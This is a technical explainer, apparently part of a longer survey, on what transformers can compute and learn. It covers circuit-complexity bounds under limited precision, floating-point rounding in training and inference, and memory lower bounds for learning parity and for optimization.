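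### Fixed, logarithmic and unbounded precision

Theorists study what a transformer can represent by asking which circuits could compute the same functions. The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the depth stays fixed as the input length n grows and the number of gates is at most polynomial in n. Depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, and each gate may have any number of inputs. TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. A majority vote is the case where k is just over half the number of inputs.

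Parity shows what threshold gates add. The parity of five bits is 1 if one, three or five of them are 1. One layer of threshold gates tests whether at least one bit is 1, whether at least two are, and so on up to five. The next layer checks for "at least one but not at least two", "at least three but not at least four" and "at least five", and an OR gate combines the results. The same design works for any number of bits at the same depth, so parity is in TC0. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that neither parity nor majority is in AC0.

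*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers can compute at different levels of precision. If the number of bits is fixed, a transformer can solve only problems in AC0 in one pass, so no single transformer can compute parity or a majority vote correctly at every input length n. If the number of bits can grow in proportion to log n, the bound rises to TC0. Transformers with unbounded precision can simulate any Turing machine if they can also write unlimited chain of thought (intermediate text that they read back before answering). A 2026 proof in the survey shows that log n precision is enough for this.

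The survey also reports that a transformer stays within AC0, even with arbitrarily precise fractions, if each attention operation copies from a single position. Copying does not require a count, whereas averaging over many positions does.

### Why log-precision transformers lie in TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) derive the bound for log n precision in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assume that the whole vector at each position fits in c·log₂ n bits, for some constant c, and build a circuit that simulates the transformer one operation at a time.

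Most of the operations have short inputs. A string of c·log₂ n bits has only n^c possible values, so a circuit can compute any function of it with a lookup table, using one AND gate for each possible value and one OR gate for each output bit. Counting the NOT gates, the table has depth 3. With n = 1,024 and c = 2, the string has 20 bits and the table has about a million rows. Comparing a query with a key takes two such strings, so the table needs about 10¹² rows. That is too many to build in practice, but the number of rows is n⁴, which is still polynomial in n. Such tables compute the initial vectors, the comparisons, the multiplications and divisions, and the small network at each position.

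Attention also has to add up n numbers, which together have too many bits for a lookup table. The circuit instead converts each floating-point number to a whole number by shifting its digits. In the 20-bit example, where half the bits store the exponent, the whole numbers are just over a thousand bits long. Threshold gates can add n such numbers at a fixed depth, which is a standard result in circuit theory. The circuit then rounds the sum back to 20 bits.

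A transformer layer uses three tables, each of depth 3, and two sums, one for the total of the attention weights and one for the average. If each sum takes depth s, the layer has depth 9 + 2s. A model with 100 layers becomes a circuit of depth 903 + 200s, including the table for the initial vectors. A longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper, because the number of layers stays the same.

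Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that one program with very little memory can print the circuit for any input length n. Without this condition, called uniformity, the circuit for each length could contain the answer to an uncomputable question, much as the digits of Siegelmann and Sontag's real weight can.

The proof uses almost nothing specific to attention, so it should apply to any design that does a fixed number of highly parallel steps. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore suggest that the parallelism that makes a model fast to train may also limit what it can compute in one pass.

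### What the bound excludes

Some problems can be ruled out without relying on any unproved hypothesis. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal tighten the bound and conclude that log-precision transformers cannot compute the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones. If the matrix records which applicants are qualified for which of an equal number of jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give every applicant a different job they are qualified for. With three applicants who are each qualified for all three jobs, it is 6.

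Most of the other exclusions are conditional. Merrill and Sabharwal list solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a given grammar generates a given sentence, but these are beyond log-precision transformers only if TC0 differs from P, which nobody has proved. For satisfiability, the condition is that TC0 differs from NP, a safer assumption than P ≠ NP because TC0 lies inside P. Even some apparently simple problems are unsettled, since nobody knows whether TC0 contains every problem that a finite automaton can solve (Lin and Barcelo, 2025, *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*).

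Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) study one such unsettled case in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*. In a tree of school topics, a student masters a topic after mastering at least two of its three prerequisites. The task is to determine whether the student masters the topic at the top, given which topics in the bottom row the student has mastered. Circuits whose depth grows with log n can do this. A proof that fixed-depth circuits cannot do it would show that log-precision transformers fail on large enough trees, but it would also settle a major open problem about TC0.

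Liu and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers on the task. Accuracy was 79.7% with 27 topics in the bottom row and 68.4% with 729, close to the 80.0% and 68.3% scored by a simple network that received only the fraction of bottom topics mastered. When training also rewarded correct answers for the intermediate topics, accuracy was nearly perfect on trees with 27 and 81 bottom topics. Transformers can therefore represent the function at those sizes, and the difficulty was in learning it from the data rather than in the TC0 limit.

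The bound also does not rule out adding multi-digit numbers, since adding two numbers is in AC0. A carry reaches a column exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and a circuit can check all the possibilities at once. Even adding n numbers is in TC0. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is therefore wrong to cite the bound and related results as showing that transformers with fixed depth and finite precision cannot add multi-digit numbers. Membership in TC0 does not prove that a transformer can do the task either, since the bound is only an upper limit on what transformers can compute. But if a model makes mistakes with carries, the cause has to be something other than this bound, such as its training.

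### Precision against width

A network could also spread a large count over several numbers. Two 8-bit numbers have 65,536 joint states, so together they can count to 65,535. If only the total number of bits matters, greater width (more numbers per position) could make up for low precision.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) proves that higher precision can make up for fixed width in a transformer, but polynomial growth in width cannot make up for fixed precision. The result covers transformers that receive extra blank tokens after the input, which give them room for more parallel work. The total number of bits at each position must grow at least as fast as log n, or the network cannot tell the positions apart. When this condition is met, a transformer with log n precision can solve exactly the problems in TC0, even if its width is fixed. With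 fixed precision, it can solve exactly the problems in AC0, a smaller class, even if its width grows as a polynomial in n.

The reason is again the sum inside attention. Several coarse numbers can together store a large count, but attention sums each number in the vector separately, and each sum has too few bits to produce the count. Conversely, two precise numbers can replace a long list of coarse ones. Svete and colleagues have a token point to position t with the pair √(1/t) and √(1 − 1/t). For positions 1,000 and 1,001, the first numbers in the pairs are 0.031623 and 0.031607, which a network can tell apart if it has enough bits.

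Precision beyond log n adds no computational power. Only the values the network computes as it runs need the extra bits, so its weights can stay coarse. The exact match with TC0 depends on the blank tokens and allows different weights for each input length, as long as a simple program can generate them. For ordinary transformers, Svete and colleagues' results give only upper limits.

### Approximating any function with rounded numbers

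The universal approximation theorem states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, which can seem to conflict with the points above. The classical proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but in 2024 Yeachan Park and colleagues proved versions for floating-point arithmetic that cover common formats, including bfloat16.

A low-precision network can still be accurate by acting as a lookup table for its rounded inputs. A single bfloat16 input has at most 65,536 possible values, so a network of threshold units can include one unit for each value that outputs 1 for that value and 0 for all others. The final unit multiplies each of these outputs by the desired answer for the corresponding value and adds the results. Only one term is nonzero, so the sum needs no rounding, and the network gives the best answer the format allows. Two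 inputs require about 4.3 billion such units, and each further input multiplies that number by 65,536.

The approximation theorem is consistent with the AC0 and TC0 bounds because it fixes the number of inputs and allows the network to be as large as necessary. The bounds apply to transformers with a fixed number of layers as the input gets longer.

### One model at one context length

A deployed model has one number format and a maximum context length, while the bounds describe inputs that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that log-precision transformers might easily solve the excluded problems when n is small. At any fixed length, the function is a finite table that a large enough depth-3 circuit can compute, so no exclusion from AC0 or TC0 applies. It is also unclear whether a real model has fixed or logarithmic precision. Hardware uses a fixed number of bits, but log₂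 n is only about 20 for a million tokens, and "proportional to log n" could mean 10 bits or 1,000, depending on the constant.

Every number format has a smallest positive number, so if a model spreads its attention evenly over too many tokens, each attention weight rounds to zero. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, this happens at around 10⁴⁰ tokens for bfloat16, 67 million for FP16 and 2,048 for an 8-bit format. The first two limits are far above the 256,000 tokens that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example of a real context window. Merrill and Sabharwal expect 8-bit language models to cope poorly with longer texts. That would apply to models that compute their attention weights in 8 bits, but not to those that only store their trained weights in 8 bits and do the rest of their arithmetic in 16 or 32.

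## Rounding errors and number formats in training and use

Training a network requires more numerical precision than running it. Gradient descent changes each weight by tiny amounts, many thousands of times, and rounding the weight after each step can erase all of these changes.

### Range and spacing

A floating-point number has a sign bit, some exponent bits and some fraction bits. Its value is ±1.f × 2^e, where f is the fraction bits, e is the exponent, and 1.f is called the significand. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², and its significand in binary is 1.101. The leading 1 is always there, so the computer doesn't store it. This is why bfloat16 has eight significant bits but stores only seven.

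In a floating-point format, the exponent bits determine the range and the fraction bits determine the spacing between neighbouring numbers. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2 and 1/64 apart between 2 and 4, and the spacing doubles at each further power of two.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Smallest value at full precision | Largest value | Next value above 1 |
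|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.000061 | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 0.000061 | 57,344 | 1.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.0156 | 448 | 1.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

FP4 has only fifteen distinct values: 0 and, with either sign, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make them usable, chips store a shared scale for each small block of numbers. In NVFP4, the format used in Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), sixteen numbers share one 8-bit scale, which brings storage to 4.5 bits per number. A further scale covers the whole matrix. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.03. A scale of 0.005 maps it to 6. With the same scale, 0.012 becomes 2.4, rounds to 2 and is decoded as 0.010, while 0.001 rounds to zero.

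One outlier can make the smaller numbers in a block round to zero. If the largest number were 0.3, the scale would be ten times as big and 0.012 would round to zero as well. Nvidia's engineers therefore mix some of the numbers together before rounding, using a random Hadamard transform. In its simplest form, it replaces a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, so 8 and 0 become 5.7 and 5.7. When two lists of numbers are mixed the same way, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives the same total as before.

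### The lost update and its remedies

Suppose a bfloat16 weight is 1 and each step of gradient descent should add 0.003. The sum, 1.003, is closer to 1 than to the next bfloat16 value, 1.0078, so the computer stores 1 every time. After 1,000 steps the weight should be 4, but it is still 1. A bfloat16 counter that goes up by 1 stops at 256 for the same reason.

As a rule of thumb, bf16 values near a weight w are about |w|/128 apart, so rounding to nearest discards any update smaller than about |w|/256 (Gao and Gao, 2026, *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*). *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) identified such discarded updates as the bottleneck when a network trains entirely in 16-bit arithmetic.

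The usual remedy is to keep two copies of every weight. The optimizer, which applies the updates, keeps a master copy in FP32 and makes a coarser copy for the multiplications, which take most of the time. In the example, the master moves to 1.003 and then to 1.006, when the bfloat16 copy jumps to 1.0078. The master copy takes four bytes per parameter (a weight or other number that training sets), or 48 gigabytes for a model with 12 billion parameters. Even Nvidia's 4-bit method keeps its master weights in FP32.

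FP16 has a different weakness, which is that its smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a slope of 10⁻⁸ becomes zero before it reaches the master copy. Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a factor such as 1,024, which multiplies every slope by the same factor and raises this one to about 10⁻⁵. The program then divides the slopes by 1,024 before it updates the master copy. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that current software lowers the factor when a value overflows and raises it after a run of steps without overflow. bfloat16 has the range of FP32 and needs no loss scaling, which helped make it the standard format for training language models.

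Stochastic rounding prevents the lost update without a master copy. It rounds a number x up or down at random, with

probability of rounding up = (x − lower neighbour) / (upper neighbour − lower neighbour).

Stochastic rounding rounds 1.003 up to 1.0078125 with probability 0.003/0.0078125 = 0.384, and otherwise down to 1. The average result is 0.384 × 1.0078125 + 0.616 × 1, which is exactly 1.003. If a weight starts at 1 and receives 100 steps of 0.003, its average is the correct value, 1.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, whereas rounding to nearest would leave it at 1.

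The drawback of stochastic rounding is the noise it adds, and the quality of the randomness matters. *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024) describes an image classifier that reached 92.85% accuracy in FP32 and 91.68% in bfloat16 with rounding to nearest. Stochastic rounding with 8 to 15 random bits per number raised the bfloat16 accuracy to between 92.86% and 92.99%. With three random bits, accuracy was about 83%, worse than with rounding to nearest, because three bits allow only probabilities in steps of one eighth and the rounded values no longer average to the original number. For language models, *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) reports better results from bfloat16 with stochastic rounding than from the usual mix of bfloat16 and FP32.

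### How many bits pretraining needs

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. An early attempt to work out how much precision this takes came from Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, who trained 465 small models at 3 to 16 bits. They proposed that low precision acts like a loss of parameters. A model with N parameters behaves like one with

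N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) · (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) · (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv)),

where the three P's are the bits for the weights, for the values passed between layers and for the keys and values in attention, and the γ's are constants fitted to the data. If every γ were 2, a billion-parameter model at 4 bits would perform like one with about 650 million. They suggested that both 16-bit training and the race to go below 4 bits might be wasteful.

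Those results are now mostly of historical interest. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and none was trained on more than 26 billion tokens. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula fits low-bit floating-point training poorly, and *QuEST* (2025), which used a better training method, found that the best precision was around 4 bits.

By 2025, 8-bit training was common enough for Nvidia to use it as the baseline for a 4-bit run. The company has since pretrained much larger models mostly in 4 bits, including the one described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, October 2026) and *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) compare methods under controlled conditions.

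| 4-bit run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compared with | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit run | under 1% for most of training, slightly above 1.5% near the end |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | short bfloat16 branches | below 0.4% on average |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | bfloat16 run | under 1.2% |
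| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | bfloat16 run | under 0.81% |
| Kim and colleagues, Quartet II method | 430 million | 12.8 billion | bfloat16 run | 1.07% |

Gaps of this size have little effect on most test scores. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 62.62%. The 12-billion-parameter model scored about three points lower than the 8-bit version on coding, which Nvidia suspects is noise.

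The figure for the largest model is less certain than the others because nobody trained a full bfloat16 version for comparison. Instead, the engineers copied the model at three points in training, continued each copy in bfloat16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses. Each copy had already been trained in 4 bits up to that point, so the comparison would miss any lasting damage from that earlier training.

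All these large runs also keep part of the network at higher precision. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists the last 15% of the layers, the attention projections and the embeddings (the initial token vectors) among these parts. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits for every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, which is a reason for caution about conclusions from shorter runs, including Kim's.

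Kim and colleagues argue that some of the rounding error never goes away. For example, if the loss is (w − 0.25)² and the network has to round w to a whole number, the best choice is 0, with a loss of 0.0625. Training keeps an exact master copy of w, which starts at 0.5, but calculates the slope at the rounded value. Each update lowers the master copy when the rounded value is 1 and raises it by a third as much when the rounded value is 0. The master copy therefore hovers around 0.5, the rounded weight is 1 on a quarter of the steps, and the loss averages 0.1875. Taking smaller steps or more steps doesn't reduce this average.

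Their formula therefore includes an error that neither more data nor more parameters can remove. It also predicts that the best precision rises with the computing budget, whereas Kumar and colleagues had found the best precision to be roughly constant. The Nemotron branches are consistent with a persistent error but suggest that it is small. For the copies made at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, the gap averaged 0.27%, 0.28% and 0.25% over the first 5 billion tokens after the switch to bfloat16, so 11 trillion more tokens of training had hardly changed it.

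A finished model is easier to round because it has no more weight updates to accumulate. The 4-bit version of the 120-billion-parameter model in Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) keeps a median of 99.62% of the bfloat16 version's accuracy across 36 benchmarks and produces text 2.43 times as fast. But Kumar and colleagues found that rounding after training does more harm to models trained on more data, and that extra data can eventually make the rounded model worse. One remedy is to round during the later stages of training as well, so that the weights adapt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes doing this for the weights that take up most of the memory, again with an FP32 master copy. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), Kimi K2 Thinking does this too, but keeps its attention weights, embeddings and output layer in bfloat16.

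### Different answers to the same prompt

Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. In bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, because each sum rounds back to 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) is 258.

This is why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a 235-billion-parameter model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

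A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines traced this to changes in how many other people are using the server. The server processes requests in batches, and for a small batch the fastest program splits each long sum among several cores, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can decide which one comes next, and every later token depends on that choice. The cause is not that the chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought, since the same calculation on the same data gives identical results every time.

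The researchers then rewrote the relevant programs so that the order no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

### Reinforcement learning with two programs

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, another program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually run one fast program, the sampler, to write the answers and another, the trainer, to compute the gradients. Both use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, so they round differently and assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. A 0.1% difference per token, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about seven over 2,000 tokens.

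To test how much this matters, Qi and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt each problem in a mathematics collection 40 times and kept the 1,460 problems it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training method should therefore get close to 100% on them. With bfloat16 in both programs, a standard method peaked at 73% in one software package and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16 in both, even a very simple method reached about 99%. For whole answers, the mismatch between the two programs was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

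Gao and Gao point to a second cause, again lost updates. The trainer keeps an FP32 master copy of the weights but sends the sampler a bfloat16 copy. Near 0.02, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so if each update is one millionth, a weight may need about 60 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 copy changes. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, only 0.4–0.5% of the sampler's weights changed per step, and the sampler lagged 50 to 150 steps behind. In one test, a single training step raised an FP32 sampler's accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 17% to 84%, while a bfloat16 sampler was still at 19% after three steps.

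Their remedy is to round the copy stochastically and calculate the slopes on that same copy. It did better in 18 of 25 matched pairs of runs, equally well in six and worse in one, with an average gain of 6.1 percentage points. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and several of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. In the one task where the remedy did worse, the lag had helped by keeping the model from switching too early to short answers without any working.

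FP16 has eight times finer spacing than bfloat16, so some of the improvement that Qi and colleagues measured may come from fewer lost updates. But disagreement between the sampler and trainer also seems harmful in itself. When Thinking Machines made the two agree to the last bit, training ran smoothly, whereas a run with the ordinary mismatch and no correction for it collapsed.

### Splitting numbers into tokens

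A model can also get arithmetic wrong because of how its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, groups digits. Some tokenizers split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 9876 + 5432 = 15308 becomes 987|6 + 543|2 = 153|08. To get the "08", the model needs the tens digits from the first token of each number and the units digits from the second. Grouping from the right gives 9|876 + 5|432 = 15|308, where each token of the answer depends only on the tokens in the same position and any carry.

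*Tokenization counts* (2024) tested this by putting a comma after every three digits, counting from the right, which forces the second grouping. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% with eight worked examples in the prompt, and from 68.5% to 95.6% with one. The weights did not change, so the model already had most of the ability to add.

The experiment shows that the encoding can matter a great deal. But it dates from early 2024, before models routinely wrote long chains of thought or ran code for arithmetic, so the 22-point gap does not indicate how well current models add.

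### Costs and limits

Almost every problem in this section has an engineering solution. Keeping a master copy of the weights takes extra memory, making answers repeatable takes extra time, and a tokenizer that groups digits from the right adds almost no overhead. The persistent error of 4-bit training is specific to a particular number format and rounding method, and a developer who needs the last half a percent can recover it by using more bits.

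A fixed number format limits learning when the number of bits a task needs grows with the size of the input. The limit is mild for exact counting in one pass, where that number grows slowly. Training on parity is much harder because the part of the gradient that depends on the secret subset shrinks exponentially with input length.

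## How memory limits what can be learned, stored and recalled

Memory limits a model in three places. During training, the learner needs working memory for what it has gathered from the data so far. For example, Gaussian elimination can recover the secret subset of a parity function, but only if the learner has room to store the examples. After training, the weights hold the facts the model has learned. When the model is in use, it needs working memory for the text it is processing.

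### Learning parity from a stream of examples

Write the secret subset as a string x of n bits, with a 1 at each secret position. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, every labelled example is then a linear equation. Suppose n = 3 and the secret positions are 1 and 3. The inputs 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0, which give

x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₂ + x₃ = 1, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0.

Adding the first equation to the third leaves x₃ = 1. The second equation then gives x₂ = 0, and the first gives x₁ = 1.

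Gaussian elimination does this systematically for any n. Each example supplies at most one bit of information about x, as the survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) points out, so no learner can learn x from many fewer than n examples. With n + 10 random examples, Gaussian elimination succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. For n = 1,000, it stores up to 1,000 equations of 1,001 bits each, which is about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

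A learner could save memory by storing a single candidate for x, testing it on new examples and moving on to the next candidate as soon as a label doesn't match. This takes little more than 1,000 bits, but there are about 10³⁰¹ candidates to go through.

Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that a learner that sees each example only once and has less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. For n = 1,000, n²/25 is 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes. The theorem doesn't specify how fast the exponential grows, so it gives no exact count of examples at that size. The exact memory threshold isn't n²/25 either. Of the versions of Gaussian elimination that Raz describes, the one that uses the least memory needs about n²/4 bits, because it rearranges the equations so that part of the table is predictable and doesn't have to be stored.

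### Why the bound needs no unproved hypothesis

Raz models every possible learner as a branching program, a chart with one column for each example the learner reads. The points in a column are the possible contents of the memory, so a learner with s bits of memory has at most 2^s points per column. Each point has one arrow for every possible labelled example, and each arrow leads to a point in the next column.

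The arrows can follow any rule, even one that would take a real computer longer than the age of the universe to work out. *Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning* (Garg, Raz and Tal, 2017) describes this as a learner with infinite computational power, limited only in its memory and its number of examples. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any similar hypothesis.

The proof is easiest to follow for a learner whose memory always holds a set of equations that x satisfies. If n is 1,000 and the learner has 40,000 bits of memory and at most 2¹⁰⁰ examples, can it ever reach a state in which it holds 200 independent equations?

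The learner gets closer to a given target set of 200 equations only when a new example is a combination of the target's equations and the ones it already holds. There are at most 400 of these equations, so their combinations cover at most 2⁴⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and a random example helps with a probability of at most 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The learner needs 200 helpful examples. The probability that they arrive at any particular 200 moments is at most 2^−120,000, and there are at most 2^20,000 ways to choose the moments, so the chance of reaching this target is at most 2^−100,000. A memory of 40,000 bits can represent only 2^40,000 targets at each of the 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so the chance of reaching any of them is below 2^−59,000.

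A few hundred thousand bits would provide enough states for this argument to fail. Raz spends most of the paper proving that a learner gains too little by storing something other than equations.

Known lower bounds on ordinary computation are much weaker. The bounds for satisfiability imply only that a program with slightly less memory than the length of the input needs a running time that grows a little faster than the input. Raz explains that an ordinary program can reread its input without using memory to store it, whereas this learner cannot go back to an example.

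The theorem also yields a cipher whose security doesn't depend on an unproved hypothesis. Two people share a secret key x of n bits. To send one bit, the sender picks a random public string, computes the parity of its bits at the positions where x is 1, and adds that parity to the message bit modulo 2. An eavesdropper with less than n²/25 bits of memory cannot find the key unless the pair use it exponentially many times. But for a key of a million bits, n²/25 bits is only five gigabytes, less memory than a typical laptop has.

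### Smaller subsets and noisy labels

Garg, Raz and Tal extended the bound to many other problems, including learning small decision trees and DNF formulas. It also applies to learners that only need to predict slightly better than chance. If the secret subset has ℓ positions, with ℓ at most n/2, a learner needs either memory of order n·ℓ or a number of examples exponential in ℓ. This rules out little when ℓ is small, since 2^ℓ is only 1,024 for a subset of ten positions.

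Learning parity takes more memory when the labels are noisy. In *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise*, Garg, Kothari and colleagues (2021) proved that if each label is correct with probability 1/2 + ε, the learner needs either memory of order n²/ε bits or exponentially many examples. Their best method stores about n/ε² examples, which takes about n²/ε² bits, and tests every candidate for x against them, which takes exponential time. For ε = 0.1, leaving constants aside, the lower bound is around 10n² bits and the method uses around 100n². They conjecture that the larger figure is the true requirement.

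### What changes when the learner can reread its data

Training programs usually keep their data on disk, so they can go through it more than once. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (Lyu, Tal and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any fixed number of passes, a parity learner still needs memory of order n², or exponentially many examples. However, the general bound for q passes divides n² by a constant times 100^(3^q). For three passes that is 10⁵⁴ times the constant, so the theorem describes how the requirement grows for enormous n but gives no useful bound for problems of a practical size. The paper also gives a method that uses about n²/log q bits, so a few extra passes can save only a little memory.

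Thousands of passes can save far more memory. Sharan, Sidford and Valiant (2019), in *Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Linear Regression with Small Error*, cite Weihao Kong's result that a learner can find the parity in polynomial time with working memory of order n if about n examples are in read-only storage. One way to do this is Wiedemann's method, which *Near-Quadratic Time Multivariate Polynomial Interpolation* (2026) applies to a different problem. The method solves Ax = b, where each row of A is an example and b lists the labels, using only products of A with a vector. The learner can compute each product in one pass through the examples while keeping only a few vectors in memory.

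The method starts from b, computes Ab, A²b and so on, and looks for a combination of these that adds up to zero. If b + Ab + A²b = 0 modulo 2, for example, then b = A(b + Ab), so x = b + Ab is a solution. For n = 1,000 this takes a few thousand passes. The learner can leave the million bits of examples on the disk instead of copying them into its working memory.

For many other learning problems, the known trade-off is more gradual. Suppose that each example has d bits and the best rule takes κ bits to write down. *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models* (2022) shows that for several such problems, a one-pass learner that uses close to the minimum number of examples, about κ, needs about dκ bits of memory. Li, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Multi-Pass Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Problems*, generalized this to N examples and L passes, where the learner needs at least about

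dκ² / (N·L)

bits, up to logarithmic factors. If d and κ are both 1,000, a single pass over 1,000 examples requires around a million bits. Ten passes over the same examples, or one pass over 10,000, lower the bound to 100,000.

None of these bounds explains why the network that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained could not learn 30-bit parities. Gaussian elimination needs about 900 bits of memory to learn them, far fewer than the network's weights contain.

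### Regression and optimization

Linear regression is the same kind of problem with real numbers in place of bits. The learner sees random vectors of d numbers, each labeled with a weighted sum of its entries, and must find the weights to within an error ε. With on the order of d²·log(1/ε) bits of memory, it can store d examples and solve the equations. Sharan and colleagues proved that with at most d²/4 bits and a very small ε, the learner needs at least on the order of d·log log(1/ε) examples.

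This penalty is tiny compared with the one for parity. For d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻³⁰, with base-2 logarithms and constants ignored, the bound multiplies the number of examples by about 7. The best low-memory method they know of, randomized Kaczmarz, multiplies it by about 100. This method adjusts its estimate just enough to fit each new example, then discards the example. Real numbers help because an approximate solution is useful and can be improved, whereas a parity rule with one wrong position is right only half the time.

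Training usually means minimizing a loss, and theorists study how memory affects this when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima. At each query, the algorithm picks a point and receives the loss and slope there. Gradient descent needs about 1/ε² queries to get within ε of the minimum, and d·log(1/ε) bits to store its current position in d dimensions. Cutting-plane methods, which use each slope to rule out part of the space, need about d·log(1/ε) queries but d²·log(1/ε) bits to describe the region that is left. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, gradient descent takes about a million queries and 10,000 bits, while a cutting-plane method takes about 7,000 queries and 10 million bits.

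Marsden, Sharan and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Convex Optimization Requires Superlinear Memory*, were the first to prove that no method can combine the low memory of gradient descent with the few queries of cutting-plane methods. They construct a loss in which a steep term hides the useful part unless the algorithm queries points nearly orthogonal to every row of a random matrix. The matrix takes about d²/2 bits to store, where d is the number of variables. An algorithm that can't store it has to keep using queries to rediscover the rows.

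In *Stronger Memory-Query Tradeoffs for Convex Optimization*, Menart, Nikolov and Shamir (July 2026) showed that the number of queries needed can rise abruptly as memory shrinks. Methods that make no random choices need at least about d^(4/3) queries with d²/log d bits of memory, but only about d with slightly more memory. For d = 1,000, that is roughly 10,000 queries instead of 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

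The effect of memory also depends on the accuracy required. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems*, study a closely related problem, in which the learner searches for a small hidden region and after each miss learns which side to search next. If ε is larger than 1/√d, extra memory does not help, because gradient descent already uses as few queries as possible. At medium accuracy, a method with as little memory as gradient descent cannot use fewer queries than gradient descent's 1/ε². At extremely high accuracy, low-memory methods can use fewer than 1/ε² queries, but Yu and Blanchard proved that the number must still grow exponentially with a power of d.

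For a network with d = 10 billion weights, 1/√d is 0.00001. If its loss were convex, more memory would help only in reaching errors smaller than that. This fits the popularity of gradient descent for large models, but it is suggestive at best because the losses of real networks aren't convex.

### How many facts fit in the weights

A parameter stored in b bits can hold at most b bits of information, and measurements show that trained models use only part of this capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The number of possible combinations determines how much information a biography contains. Excluding the name, this is 47.6 bits per person, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which uses the same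 test. With a million people, each name adds about 7 bits, for a total of about 55 million bits.

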